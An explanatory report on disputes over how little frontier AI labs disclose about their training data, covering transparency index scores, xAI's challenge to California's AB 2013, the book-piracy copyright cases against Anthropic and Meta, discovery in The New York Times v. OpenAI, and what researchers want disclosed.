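# Disputes over frontier AI labs withholding training data details

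## What labs disclose about training data, and how little it is

Training data is the text, images and other material an AI model learns from. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, by feeding this material to a neural network and adjusting the network until it predicts the material well. The choice of material affects which languages a model handles well and how closely it can reproduce a given author. Developers used to describe that choice in some detail, but the leading ones now do so in a few sentences, and copyright owners, researchers and legislators want them to disclose more.

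Developers train a model in stages. Pre-training uses almost all of the data, as the model works through trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and learns to predict the next one. Post-training, or fine-tuning, then turns this predictor into an assistant using smaller, more deliberately chosen datasets: answers that hired people write, their judgements about which of two answers is better, and tasks such as coding problems on which the model practises by trial and error. This trial-and-error training, called reinforcement learning, has grown, and Wan, Klyman and colleagues observe in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) that it shifts the focus away from pre-training on the internet.

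Most training data still comes from the public web. A developer can gather pages with its own crawler, a program that collects web pages automatically, or use pages others have collected, often from Common Crawl, a free public archive. It can also download public datasets, license articles and posts from news publishers and online platforms, reuse its customers' conversations, pay contractors to write new examples, or generate synthetic data with a model. It can also buy and scan books, license them, or download pirated copies from a shadow library such as Library Genesis.

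A reader who wants to know which data sources a company used will usually start with the system card (some companies call it a model card), which a developer publishes with a model to describe how it was made and tested, what it can do and what risks it poses. Customers and outside researchers use it to judge the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model with different safeguards, runs to more than 200 pages, with chapters on hacking, misaligned behaviour and the model's welfare. Its introduction covers the sources of the training data in seven sentences.

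### From GPT-3's table to seven sentences

Readers got more detail in 2020, when OpenAI published *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al.), the paper that introduced GPT-3. It includes a table listing the size of each pre-training dataset and its share of the training mix.

| Dataset | Tokens (billions) | Weight in the mix |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, filtered | 410 | 60% |
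| WebText2 (pages that Reddit users had linked to) | 19 | 22% |
| Books1 | 12 | 8% |
| Books2 | 55 | 8% |
| Wikipedia | 3 | 3% |

OpenAI's GPT-3 paper included figures that outsiders can use. Common Crawl made up about 82% of the tokens but only 60% of the training mix, because OpenAI gave more weight to smaller collections that it considered better. During training, the model went through Wikipedia more than three times and through less than half of Common Crawl. The paper also described the filtering, which cut 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes. But OpenAI described Books1 and Books2 only as internet-based collections of books and listed no titles.

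Three years later, OpenAI stopped describing its training data in detail. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) said the company had used publicly available data, such as internet data, and data licensed from third parties. The report gave no further details about how OpenAI built the dataset, and none about the model's size, hardware or training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models".

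Anthropic's 2026 passage discloses somewhat more than the GPT-4 report, but is still closer to it than to the GPT-3 table. Anthropic lists the ingredients of what it calls a "proprietary mix": material publicly available online, public and private datasets, and synthetic data produced by other models. It gives no names, sizes or proportions. "Private datasets" could mean licensed news archives, purchased books or work by contractors, and the "other models" could be earlier versions of Claude or another company's products. Anthropic also mentions cleaning and filtering the data, "including deduplication and classification". Deduplication removes repeated text, and classification sorts text by some property. Anthropic doesn't name the property, so outsiders can't tell whether the filtering targeted spam, pornography or instructions for making weapons.

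Four of the other five sentences are about crawling, and they are the most useful part. Anthropic names its crawler, ClaudeBot, so site owners who object know what to block. They usually do this with a robots.txt file, which lists what crawlers may and may not collect. Anthropic says it follows "industry-standard practices" for these files, which is slightly weaker than promising to obey them. It also says that ClaudeBot does not access pages behind passwords, sign-ins or CAPTCHAs (puzzles that screen out bots), and that site owners can easily tell when it has visited.

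All of this covers only the data Anthropic collects itself. If one of the public or private datasets contains pages that another party's crawler gathered, readers cannot tell what rules that crawler followed. Anthropic also states that it conducts "due diligence" on its training data but does not say what it checks for, and the passage does not use the word "book." Separately, Anthropic gives the model's knowledge cutoff as June 2026.

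The wording also changes from model to model. The *Anthropic Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) preserves the equivalent passage for Claude 4, a 2025 model. It lists non-public data from third parties, data from labelling services and paid contractors, data from Claude users who had opted in, and data Anthropic generated internally. The 2026 passage on sources now mentions synthetic data explicitly but no longer mentions users or third parties. Contractors are covered in a short separate section on working conditions. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic changed its practice or only its wording.

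OpenAI has started naming Common Crawl as a training data source again. It lists Common Crawl in its *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content*, which EU law requires it to publish.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI) measures how much model developers disclose, scoring them out of 100 each year. Researchers use the term "foundation model" for a large model that serves as the base for many products. A group from Stanford, Princeton and MIT created the index in 2023, and the latest edition came out in December 2025.

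The score is the number of disclosure indicators, out of 100, that a company meets. Wan and colleagues devote twenty of them to data. Twelve cover acquisition, including which methods the developer used, which public datasets, which licensors, and what it paid them. Three cover processing. The last five cover the finished collection's size, its languages, its subject areas, whether any third party has access to it, and whether an outsider could reconstruct it from the description. For most kinds of source, the team asks only for the five largest by volume, a concession it made partly after talking to the companies.

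The team asked 23 developers for a report on their flagship models. Seven agreed, including OpenAI, Google and Meta. For six others, including Anthropic and xAI, the researchers compiled the report from public documents, with an AI agent also searching for information. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia declined to take part. Two team members then scored every indicator independently. They agreed in 89.4% of cases and discussed the rest. The companies could then see and contest their scores, and the average score rose by almost ten points at this stage.

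The first indicator covers the methods a developer uses to acquire data. The team's checklist includes existing public datasets, crawling, data from the company's own products, licensing, human-made data, model-generated data and other methods. For Claude 4, Stanford CRFM quotes the passage described above and concludes that Anthropic crawls, uses data from its own products, licenses data, employs human annotators and generates synthetic data. It gives Anthropic a score of 1. Even this score took some interpretation, because Anthropic had written only of data "we generated internally", which the scorers took to mean synthetic data.

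The published report also includes a sample answer that the index team wrote to show companies what would earn the point. In the sample, an imaginary developer states that humans create no new data for it and that it uses no data from its other products. Anyone skimming the report could mistake this for Anthropic's reply, but Anthropic actually answered that humans do create new data for it and that it does use data from its other products.

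OpenAI got a 0 on the same indicator. According to Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, the company said it had used "diverse datasets" for its o3 model, including information publicly available on the internet, information from third-party partnerships, and information that users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate. The scorers found the methods unclear. The two companies' answers are rather similar, so a single point on this index shouldn't bear much weight.

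Asked about the five largest public datasets in its training data, Anthropic answered that the information is proprietary. Wan and colleagues counted that reply on 27 of the 100 indicators. OpenAI's entry is "Not disclosed", as are most of its entries on data.

### The 2025 scores

The thirteen companies averaged 40.69 out of 100 in 2025, compared with an average of 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney tied for last with 14. The leading labs scored much lower on training data than they did overall. The table converts the percentages that Wan and colleagues report into counts of indicators and includes IBM for comparison.

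| Company and model | Data acquisition (of 12) | Data properties (of 5) | Total (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | 4 (33%) | 0 (0%) | 41 |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 4 (33%) | 1 (20%) | 31 |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 3 (25%) | 0 (0%) | 46 |
| OpenAI, o3 | 1 (8%) | 0 (0%) | 35 |
| xAI, Grok 3 | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) | 14 |
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | 12 (100%) | 5 (100%) | 95 |

(The paper is inconsistent on two totals, giving Anthropic 46 in one place and 43 in another, and Meta 31 and 28. Only the higher pair reproduces the stated average.)

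OpenAI earned its single point for naming its crawler, GPTBot, and explaining how to block it. Anthropic earned its three points for disclosing its acquisition methods, its crawler, and the notice it gives users whose conversations it may train on. Meta earned its point under data properties for disclosing the size of its dataset. Data properties was the lowest-scoring topic in the index, averaging 15% across all thirteen companies, and eight of them scored zero on it. Only IBM named the sources of its licensed data, although the press has reported widely on other companies' licensing deals.

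IBM's perfect marks are evidence that a commercial developer can disclose this information. Wan and colleagues infer from the spread in companies' marks that organisational choice matters a good deal, alongside general pressures such as copyright lawsuits. But IBM is an unusual case. It advertises its models to businesses as an alternative to ones trained on pirated data, so openness helps its sales. It also said that an 8-billion-parameter Granite 3 model cost about $10 million, which is very little by frontier standards. Its example is therefore weaker evidence about a lab whose rivals would study a dataset list closely.

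Labs that release a model's weights, the learned numbers that let anyone download and run it, may still disclose little about its training data. Alibaba and DeepSeek both release weights, but each scored one out of five on data properties, again for disclosing dataset size. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases and finds that none provides the data information that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. As an example of full release outside that group, it cites a public consortium in Switzerland that published weights, data and training code together.

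### What the index can't measure

The drop in the average score from 58 to about 41 has become the headline result, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also reports that transparency declined in 2025. The two averages aren't strictly comparable, because the team rewrote the questions between editions. Of the 100 indicators, 55 are new and only nine are unchanged, and several of the revised ones are stricter. The team also scored four companies for the first time, all of them below the average. For the nine companies in both editions, the published scores imply a fall of five or six points, to about 49, rather than 17 points. Some companies' scores changed much more. IBM gained 31 points and Writer gained 16, while Meta lost 29 and Mistral lost 37.

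Individual developers' answers to the same question in different years are better evidence of a retreat. The Israeli developer AI21 Labs told the index team in 2024 that it had trained on 1.2 trillion tokens, but gave no figure in 2025. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that participation also fell, with 30% of the developers the team contacted agreeing to submit a report, down from 74%.

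Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high on average as those whose reports the team compiled, partly because a company can disclose information in its report that it had never published. This is a reason for caution about xAI's zeros, but it makes OpenAI's score look worse, since OpenAI wrote its own report and still met only one of the twelve data acquisition indicators. All these scores are for the companies' flagship models as of May 2025, which they have since replaced.

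The index also measures disclosure rather than accuracy, because the team works from documents and doesn't inspect the data behind them. A developer earns the crawling point by naming its crawler and describing the opt-out, but nobody tests whether the crawler respects it. A company can earn the point on payments for licensed data without revealing a price, by stating that its contracts forbid it to disclose the terms. A developer that left a collection of pirated books off its list of sources would lose no points unless the omission came to light some other way.

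## The case for withholding, and its test in California

AI companies mostly defend their secrecy on grounds of competition. Rival labs can buy the same chips and read the same research papers, but a model also depends on which text its developer found, what it discarded and how often it repeated the rest. Working this out is expensive because developers have to train many smaller models on different mixes and compare them. Rivals could avoid that expense if the developer published its choices. OpenAI disclosed some of them in its GPT-3 table, and cited competition when it stopped doing so with GPT-4.

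xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, makes this argument at length in *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), which asks a court to block a California disclosure law. It claims that its dataset sources, dataset sizes and cleaning methods are trade secrets, meaning business information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes steps to protect. xAI argues that if it named its sources, competitors "would immediately move to acquire the sources they are missing". They could also use the size of its datasets to help find gaps in their own, and learn from its cleaning methods which data xAI thinks is worth having. xAI adds that even a mix of public material can qualify as a trade secret, because a rival would still have to discover the combination. It says it protects this information with confidentiality agreements, time-limited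 access and simulated security breaches.

This argument is more convincing for some details than for others. xAI gives the example of legal data, where most developers might use court websites while a few use Justia, a free legal site, or the Government Publishing Office. These sources are well known, so a competitor that learned of them would gain little. xAI's other example is a collection of legal briefs that a developer has assembled from non-public sources. The worry is more reasonable in that case, since a competitor could build or license a similar collection. It is also more reasonable for exact proportions and filtering rules.

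Contracts for licensed data may also forbid the developer to reveal their terms. If the developer names the seller, rivals learn whom they could approach for a license.

The quantity of training data also makes disclosure difficult. A training set can draw on billions of web pages, copyright arises automatically when someone writes a page, and no register lists all the owners. xAI complains that it would have to locate, catalogue and summarise data for every model since 2022, at a cost that rises with the age of the model. Small developers deserve more sympathy than xAI on this point. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that does not favour corporate secrecy, opposed AB 412, a separate California bill that would have required developers to document the copyrighted works they trained on. Mullin (2025), in *California A.B. 412 Stalls Out*, called the bill a threat to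 small developers. But this objection is to listing individual works, and it has much less force against a page of general description.

### Lawsuits and the two Llama papers

The labs also hold that training on copyrighted work is lawful, and that in the United States it is fair use. A lab that believes this may still have good reason not to name the books it trained on. US law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work that a defendant wilfully infringes, so a suit over a few hundred thousand books is a serious risk even for a company that expects to win. Plaintiffs also need facts to start with. If a complaint merely guesses at copying, a judge can dismiss it before discovery, the stage at which each side must give the other relevant evidence.

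Meta supplied such facts itself in February 2023, when its paper on the first LLaMA model listed seven data sources and their shares of the training data. Books made up 4.5%, and Meta wrote that some of them came from Books3, part of a public collection called the Pile. The Pile's creators had already said that Books3 came from Bibliotik, a site for sharing pirated books. In July the comedian Sarah Silverman and the novelists Richard Kadrey and Christopher Golden sued Meta. Their complaint cited the LLaMA paper, traced Books3 to Bibliotik, and alleged that Books3 included their books.

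Meta released Llama 2 eleven days later and named no datasets in the accompanying paper. It described the data only as a new mix of about 2 trillion tokens from publicly available sources, with nothing from its own products or services. It did report some other details, including that roughly 90% of the data was in English.

The episode is good evidence that disclosure can lead to a lawsuit, but weaker evidence of why Meta stopped naming its datasets. Meta may have been reacting to the lawsuit, but eleven days is very little time for one complaint to have changed the paper. The legal risk was already visible, though, because artists had been suing the makers of image generators since January. In the paper, Meta gives no reason for the change, and it may also have wanted to keep the dataset names from competitors.

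Companies generally cite competition as their reason for withholding, while critics infer that they fear lawsuits. In its motion, xAI does not list copyright suits among the harms it expects, although two of the cases it cites to show that training data is sensitive are copyright suits against OpenAI and Stability AI. A fear of lawsuits would still be reasonable. The law firm Jones Walker points out in its commentary *When Courts Become The Regulator* (2026) that California's summaries could give copyright plaintiffs information they have been fighting to get through discovery.

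Open Future, a European non-profit that works on digital policy, has suggested that labs may withhold details to hide how similar their training data is. xAI conceded part of this in its complaint, writing that "many AI companies will have overlap in the datasets they use". That doesn't prove Open Future right, since two labs could share 90% of their data and compete on the rest. But it does mean that a lab claiming a secret should be able to tell at least a judge which part of its data is secret.

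### What AB 2013 requires

California's governor signed AB 2013 in September 2024, and since 1 January 2026 developers of generative AI have had to post a "high-level summary" of their training data on their own websites. The law applies to any person or company that builds or substantially modifies a system for public use in California, whether or not users pay, and it covers systems released since the start of 2022. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the statute has no minimum company size and no general exemption for models with downloadable weights. A hobbyist who fine-tunes an open model and offers it to the public may therefore have the same duty as OpenAI.

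The summary must cover twelve topics:

1. the sources or owners of the datasets
2. how the datasets serve the system's intended purpose
3. the number of data points, for which ranges will do, or estimates where a dataset keeps changing
4. the types of data points
5. whether the datasets include material under copyright, trademark or patent, or are entirely in the public domain
6. whether the developer bought or licensed them
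7. whether they include personal information
8. whether they include aggregate consumer information
9. any cleaning or processing, and its purpose
10. when the developer collected the data, and whether it is still collecting
11. when it first used the datasets
12. whether it used synthetic data

No item on the list requires an inventory of individual works. Popular AI gives the example of an illustrator who wants to know whether Grok trained on one of their drawings. A summary might give them a source and a range of dates, but they would have to search from there.

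The exemptions cover systems used solely for security and integrity, systems used solely to operate aircraft, and national security or defence systems available only to federal bodies. Hattingh (2026) notes in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* that there is no exemption for trade secrets. This is unusual. For example, SB 53, California's law on catastrophic risks from AI, lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish.

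AB 2013 also sets no penalties. California would probably have to enforce it through its Unfair Competition Law, and the state's Justice Department has asked for money from that law's fund to do so. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, reported in January that the attorney general had not begun enforcement or issued guidance, so companies had to decide for themselves what "high-level" means.

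### What the companies posted

The labs took California's requirement for a "high-level summary" of training data to mean a very general one. OpenAI sorts the data behind all its systems into a few broad groups: public material, data from partnerships, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. It says it began collecting data around 2018. Most of those categories already appeared in the answer that scored zero on the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Because OpenAI describes its systems together, readers also can't match a source to a particular model.

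xAI posted its summary on 30 December 2025, the day after it sued. It too names broad groups, such as public internet data and third-party material. In its motion xAI calls this a precaution, "a high-level, limited disclosure that does not reveal its trade secrets". Sokhansanj describes both OpenAI's and Anthropic's postings as high-level and general, OpenAI's "particularly so", which puts Anthropic slightly ahead in a slow race.

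These postings weaken xAI's case, since two of its main competitors posted summaries without suing and without obvious harm. Sokhansanj argues that if the attorney general accepts those summaries, xAI would have to show why the same level of detail would harm it more than it harmed its competitors. But all three companies may have posted less than the law requires, in which case their postings are weak evidence of how much harm full compliance would do.

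### xAI's claims against the law

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in federal court on 29 December 2025. In January it asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop the state from enforcing AB 2013 against it while the case went on. To get one, xAI had to show that it was likely to win in the end.

xAI's first claim rests on the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property for public use without paying for it. The Supreme Court accepted in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that a trade secret can be property. xAI argues that a secret's whole value lies in keeping others out, so a law that forces its owner to publish it takes all of that value. Hattingh knows of no case won with this version of the argument, which courts developed mainly for land and other physical property. The argument would also require a direct link between the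 twelve topics and an actual secret. A developer with a new filtering method, for instance, could disclose that it filters its data without revealing the method.

xAI has a more orthodox fallback, under which a court weighs the economic damage, the public purpose and what the company could reasonably have expected when it invested. It began developing models in the spring of 2023, months before a legislator introduced the bill in January 2024. Hattingh replies that California already requires disclosures about cleaning products, cookware and pesticides, and that nobody in so new an industry could count on the rules staying as they were. The retroactive part of the law is harder to defend. A company can avoid future duties by leaving the California market, but it can't go back and un-release a model from 2023.

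California's supporters compare AB 2013 to an ingredient label, as Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) does on behalf of a coalition of scholars and civil society groups. Against them, xAI can point to *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), in which a federal appeals court in Boston struck down a Massachusetts law on Fifth Amendment grounds because it made tobacco companies disclose the ingredients of each brand. That ruling doesn't bind courts in California, and a brand-by-brand ingredient list is far more specific than anything OpenAI has posted, but the comparison with food labels still doesn't settle the dispute.

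xAI's second claim is that the law compels speech, which the First Amendment restricts much as it restricts censorship. xAI wants strict scrutiny, under which the state must show a compelling interest and a law closely fitted to it. It argues that the exemptions favour some kinds of AI over others, and that legislators really wanted to influence what models say by exposing "biased" data. It also argues that the information is useless to consumers, who care how well a model works. Only competitors, on this view, have the expertise to use it.

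Finally, xAI calls the law too vague to obey. The statute does not define "dataset" or "data point", and xAI says it can't tell whether a summary should run to 100 words or 100 pages. The twelve topics are also only a minimum, because the law describes the summary as "including, but not limited to" them. This may be xAI's best practical point, since the three companies' postings bear little resemblance to a detailed answer to twelve questions.

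California answers that the summaries are factual product information, which helps people compare systems and judge their possible biases and limits. Its main argument is that the law requires general descriptions and that xAI has not identified any specific secret it would have to publish.

### The ruling of 4 March 2026

Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction, largely for that last reason, but he accepted that xAI had the right to sue. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that the state had declined to rule out enforcement against xAI, so the company faced a credible threat. This was a little awkward for California, which argued that the law demands little but would not promise that xAI had done enough.

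On the property claim, Bernal agreed that datasets and details about them could in theory be trade secrets. But he said xAI had offered "generalizations and hypotheticals about the AI model development industry" (quoted in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026). It had not alleged that its own datasets were unique or notably larger or smaller than its competitors', or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. xAI could have asked to file such details under seal, which courts routinely allow, rather than reveal them in a public complaint.

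xAI came closest on free speech. Bernal reasoned that a law requiring a company to speak directly to the public normally faces strict scrutiny, unless the speech is commercial. He found that these summaries probably are commercial speech, because they help people choose between products. That brought the test down to intermediate scrutiny, under which the law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary. (Jones Walker's account has him using a more lenient framework for factual disclosures, named after the *Zauderer* case, but PPC Land and Popular AI both report intermediate scrutiny.) He found it hard to believe that no consumer could make use of the information. The talk of biased data, he noted, came from a labour federation's advocacy and not from the statute or any legislator.

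But the record contained too little evidence for him to say whether the law goes further than it needs to. According to *Trade Secrets 2026* (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, 2026), he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on this claim, but an injunction requires that success be likely. He also rejected the vagueness claim for now, noting that xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint without apparent difficulty.

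So Bernal did not hold that AB 2013 is constitutional. He also did not decide whether xAI's data sources are trade secrets, how much detail a summary needs, or whether the law covers systems a company licenses from someone else. xAI could have tried to supply the missing evidence in his court, but it appealed instead, and he paused the case at that point.

### The appeal

xAI's appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, makes a sharper criticism of the ruling than its original motion could. As MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026) summarises the opening brief, xAI argues that California had offered only "consumer curiosity" as its interest, and that Bernal acknowledged this was not enough. He then refused the injunction anyway, on the chance that the state might come up with something better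 later. Since the government normally has to justify a restriction on speech, this is a serious objection if xAI has described the ruling fairly. In a reply brief in September, xAI added that even a partial account of its sources could tip off rivals about what to collect.

Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports that the state now relies on "an important governmental interest" in transparency to the public. In *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), the Knight Institute, a free-speech group, describes its own brief supporting California. The brief argues for relaxed First Amendment review of laws that help accurate information about products reach the public. The group opposes a free-speech claim here partly because other laws could fall with AB 2013. Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, warn that a broad win for xAI would give companies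 a way to attack every state AI transparency law, including SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Both work for the group behind the ingredient-label brief, so they have an interest in making the stakes sound high. But the worry has some basis, because xAI's speech argument doesn't depend on anything specific to training data. A win on trade secrets alone would do less damage, since legislators could add an exemption like the one in SB 53 or have companies report to a regulator in confidence.

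The judges heard the case on 18 November 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends, which is a fair question because the law's list of topics is open-ended. By 28 November the court had not published a decision. It is reviewing only the refusal of temporary relief, so its ruling could leave xAI's constitutional claims undecided. AB 2013 stays in force in the meantime.

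## The case for disclosure from copyright owners and researchers

Copyright owners want to know whether a developer used their work, but AB 2013 doesn't require developers to tell them. Matulionyte (2026), in *AI, Copyright and Data Transparency*, explains that without this information, an owner can't prove the copying needed for an infringement claim or negotiate a license. Owners therefore rely on indirect evidence, such as a chatbot repeating passages of their work or the developer's disclosures about an older model. When The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, its complaint discussed the datasets behind GPT-2 and GPT-3 because OpenAI had published almost nothing about GPT-4's.

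Owners who have opted out of training also can't easily tell whether developers have used their work. EU law lets commercial developers copy works for data mining unless the owner has reserved that right, and a developer that ignores the opt-out infringes copyright. Site owners can tell when Anthropic's crawler, ClaudeBot, has visited, but not whether the company got the same pages from Common Crawl, a data vendor, or another site that had reposted them.

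A summary by category is little help with any of this, because it doesn't identify individual works. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, rank disclosures by how much of the data they open up. Descriptions of sources, sizes and processing rank lowest. "Membership access", which lets someone submit a document and learn whether it is in the training data, is one level higher. Samples come next, and then the whole dataset. They conclude that copyright owners need at least membership access, which neither California nor the EU requires.

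A searchable list of the works in a training dataset would let copyright owners check whether theirs were included, but making one can be difficult. Buick (2025), in *Copyright and AI training data*, notes that scraped material often has no reliable title or author attached. This objection is strong for web pages and much weaker for books, which come with titles, authors and ISBNs. Publishing the full dataset would be worse than publishing a list, since it would give copyrighted works away to everyone. A developer could also answer queries without publishing the list, though it would have to stop rivals from rebuilding the list by submitting a few million titles.

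Some copyright scholars reject demands for disclosure altogether. As Matulionyte reports, Matthew Sag, Pamela Samuelson and Christopher Sprigman argued to the US Copyright Office that training is fair use, so owners have no right at stake and no legitimate interest in knowing what a developer used. This argument would hold if training were lawful everywhere, however the developer got its copies, but American judges have left room for infringement, and the UK's exception for data mining covers only non-commercial use. Buick, who supports disclosure, argues that it only helps owners enforce the rights they already have, so even a perfect list of training data would do little for them where the law gives them little protection.

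### Bartz v. Anthropic

The writers Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic in August 2024. Their complaint focused on Books3, the pirated collection also at issue in the suit against Meta, but discovery uncovered much more. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025) found that Anthropic had downloaded over seven million pirated copies of books from Books3, Library Genesis (LibGen) and the Pirate Library Mirror. According to the order, Anthropic also downloaded a catalogue for each of the two larger collections, with fields such as title, author and ISBN. Anthropic therefore already had most of what a searchable list of these books requires.

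Anthropic also bought printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned the pages. Filings unsealed in January 2026 revealed that it called this Project Panama. An internal project document said "We don't want it to be known that we are working on this", according to a Washington Post report quoted in Price's *Inside an AI Start-Up's Plan to Scan and Dispose of Millions* (2026). beSpacific's *Inside an AI start-up's plan to scan and dispose of millions*, drawing on the same report, puts the cost at tens of millions of dollars.

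Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training on the books was fair use, and so was scanning books that Anthropic had bought. But he held that Anthropic had no right to stock a permanent library with pirated copies (Sookman, 2025). So the scanning project Anthropic had hidden turned out to be lawful. Nobody could be sure of that when the company expanded the project in early 2024, so the secrecy may reflect legal caution. It may equally reflect a wish to keep the idea from competitors.

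Anthropic settled the claims over the pirated copies for $1.5 billion, and the court gave final approval on 20 July 2026. The settlement covers 482,460 books on a Works List, which anyone can search on the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website. It pays about $3,000 per book before costs and fees. The court's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) reports that owners had claimed 91.3% of the listed works by April. Owners evidently use a list of works when they get one, although the payment and mailed notices must also have encouraged claims.

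The list omits most of what Anthropic downloaded. A book qualified only if it had an ISBN or an Amazon identifier and its owner had registered it with the US Copyright Office in time. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) says that foreign and unregistered works made up the vast majority of the pirated books. The court refused several Italian publishers' request to expand the list, but noted that owners of unlisted works keep their right to sue.

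The settlement's list of books is also not a list of training data. Anthropic states in the settlement that no part of the LibGen or Pirate Library Mirror collections was in the training data of any model it has released commercially. An author who finds their book on the list therefore knows that Anthropic downloaded it, but not whether Claude was trained on it. The statement does not mention Books3 or the scanned books.

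### Kadrey v. Meta

The suit against Meta began with one sentence about Books3 in the LLaMA paper, and discovery again led to LibGen. In filings that became public in early 2025, the authors said that Meta had downloaded at least 81.7 terabytes from shadow libraries through the site Anna's Archive. According to an internal memo, Meta's AI team had approval to use LibGen for Llama 3 after "escalation to MZ", apparently meaning Mark Zuckerberg.

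The filings also contain the best direct evidence of why a lab withheld details of its training data. A Meta product director proposed several ways to reduce the legal risk of using LibGen, including not disclosing that the company had used it. Another employee worried that licensing even a single book would undermine Meta's fair use defence. This evidence covers only one company and one dataset, and it doesn't show why Meta had stopped naming its sources with Llama 2, but it gives some support to critics who suspect a legal motive.

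Meta also tried to keep much of this material sealed. Judge Vince Chhabria refused, writing that the request was meant to avoid bad publicity rather than to protect business information that competitors could use. Courts won't always be this sceptical, but companies' claims of commercial sensitivity need checking.

The authors still lost their claim over training. In June 2025 Chhabria ruled that Meta's use of their books was fair, because they had brought too little evidence that its models would flood the market with competing books. Disclosure had given them evidence of copying but couldn't supply evidence of this harm. He stressed that the ruling covered only the thirteen authors before him and that better evidence could change the result in other cases. He left open a separate claim that Meta had distributed pirated books by using file-sharing software that can upload pieces of a file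 while downloading the rest. The two sides were still disputing that claim in early 2026.

### The New York Times v. OpenAI

OpenAI let the Times search its training data during discovery, under confidentiality. It provided two virtual machines on which experts for the Times and the Daily News, which had also sued, could look for the newspapers' articles. In a parallel suit by book authors, the agreed procedure required reviewers to sign a confidentiality agreement and work in a secure room, without recording devices, on a computer with no internet connection.

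In November 2024 the publishers told the court that they had spent more than 150 hours searching the training data when OpenAI's engineers erased the search data on one of the machines. OpenAI recovered much of it, but without the original file names and folders, which the publishers needed to show where their articles had been used. The publishers said they had no reason to think the deletion was deliberate, and OpenAI blamed a settings change that the publishers had requested.

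Shen and colleagues warn that an inspector who searches for exact strings of words will miss paraphrases and translations. Testing the finished model is also inconclusive, because a model can sometimes reproduce a passage that was never in its training data as a whole by combining fragments. A developer that offered a query tool would therefore still have to explain what counts as a match.

Judge Sidney Stein allowed the main copyright claims to proceed in April 2025. The parties were still arguing about evidence in January 2026, when he upheld an order for OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations. Authors whose suits he is hearing alongside the Times's have learned more about Books1 and Books2, the two unexplained entries in the GPT-3 table, whose contents they say came from LibGen. OpenAI deleted both datasets in 2022, and the two sides have fought over its internal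 messages about why it did so.

### Who gets to see the evidence

Discovery has produced far more detail than any system card, but only people who can already sue can use it. Matulionyte notes that many owners can't afford it, particularly when a developer claims trade secrets, and that it doesn't help someone who only wants to sell a license. In both book cases, public knowledge of Books3 gave the authors enough to start with, but a company that has disclosed nothing is harder to sue.

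Evidence of what a model was trained on may also no longer exist. US law has not required developers to keep records of their training data, and Matulionyte quotes other scholars who report that company lawyers advise developers to destroy training material after use. Buick cites a 2024 Washington Post investigation that found many companies keep no internal records for fear that they will be used in court. It is generally not possible to reconstruct a list of sources from a finished model.

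Much of what the parties exchange also stays confidential. In Bartz, some filings remained sealed until 21 January 2026, less than three weeks before the deadline for authors to leave the settlement or object to it. Two authors complained that this gave them too little time. The court answered that its public rulings already contained enough facts for an informed choice. That may be right about the settlement, but people outside the case had no say in which facts they could see.

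### What researchers want to know

AI researchers want disclosure for reasons that don't depend on who wins these suits. One is to distinguish a model's ability from its memory of the training data. Researchers measure models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, and a model trained on those questions can score well without being able to solve similar ones. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem in a well-known mathematics test. It reproduced the remaining text exactly for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for a comparable Llama model. It did so for none of the problems in a newer test, released after the model. This is persuasive evidence that the older questions were in the training data, but the researchers had to infer it because they didn't have the yes-or-no query that authors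 want, which would have let them check.

Researchers also want to trace bias in models back to the training data. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach et al., 2025) labelled the people in a public set of 400 million captioned images by perceived gender and race. It found that the data disproportionately linked men, and people who appeared Black or Middle Eastern, with crime. It also found that simple co-occurrences in the data could account for 60–70% of the gender bias measured in the image models CLIP and Stable Diffusion. Outside researchers can't do this analysis for GPT-6 or Gemini because OpenAI and Google withhold the training data.

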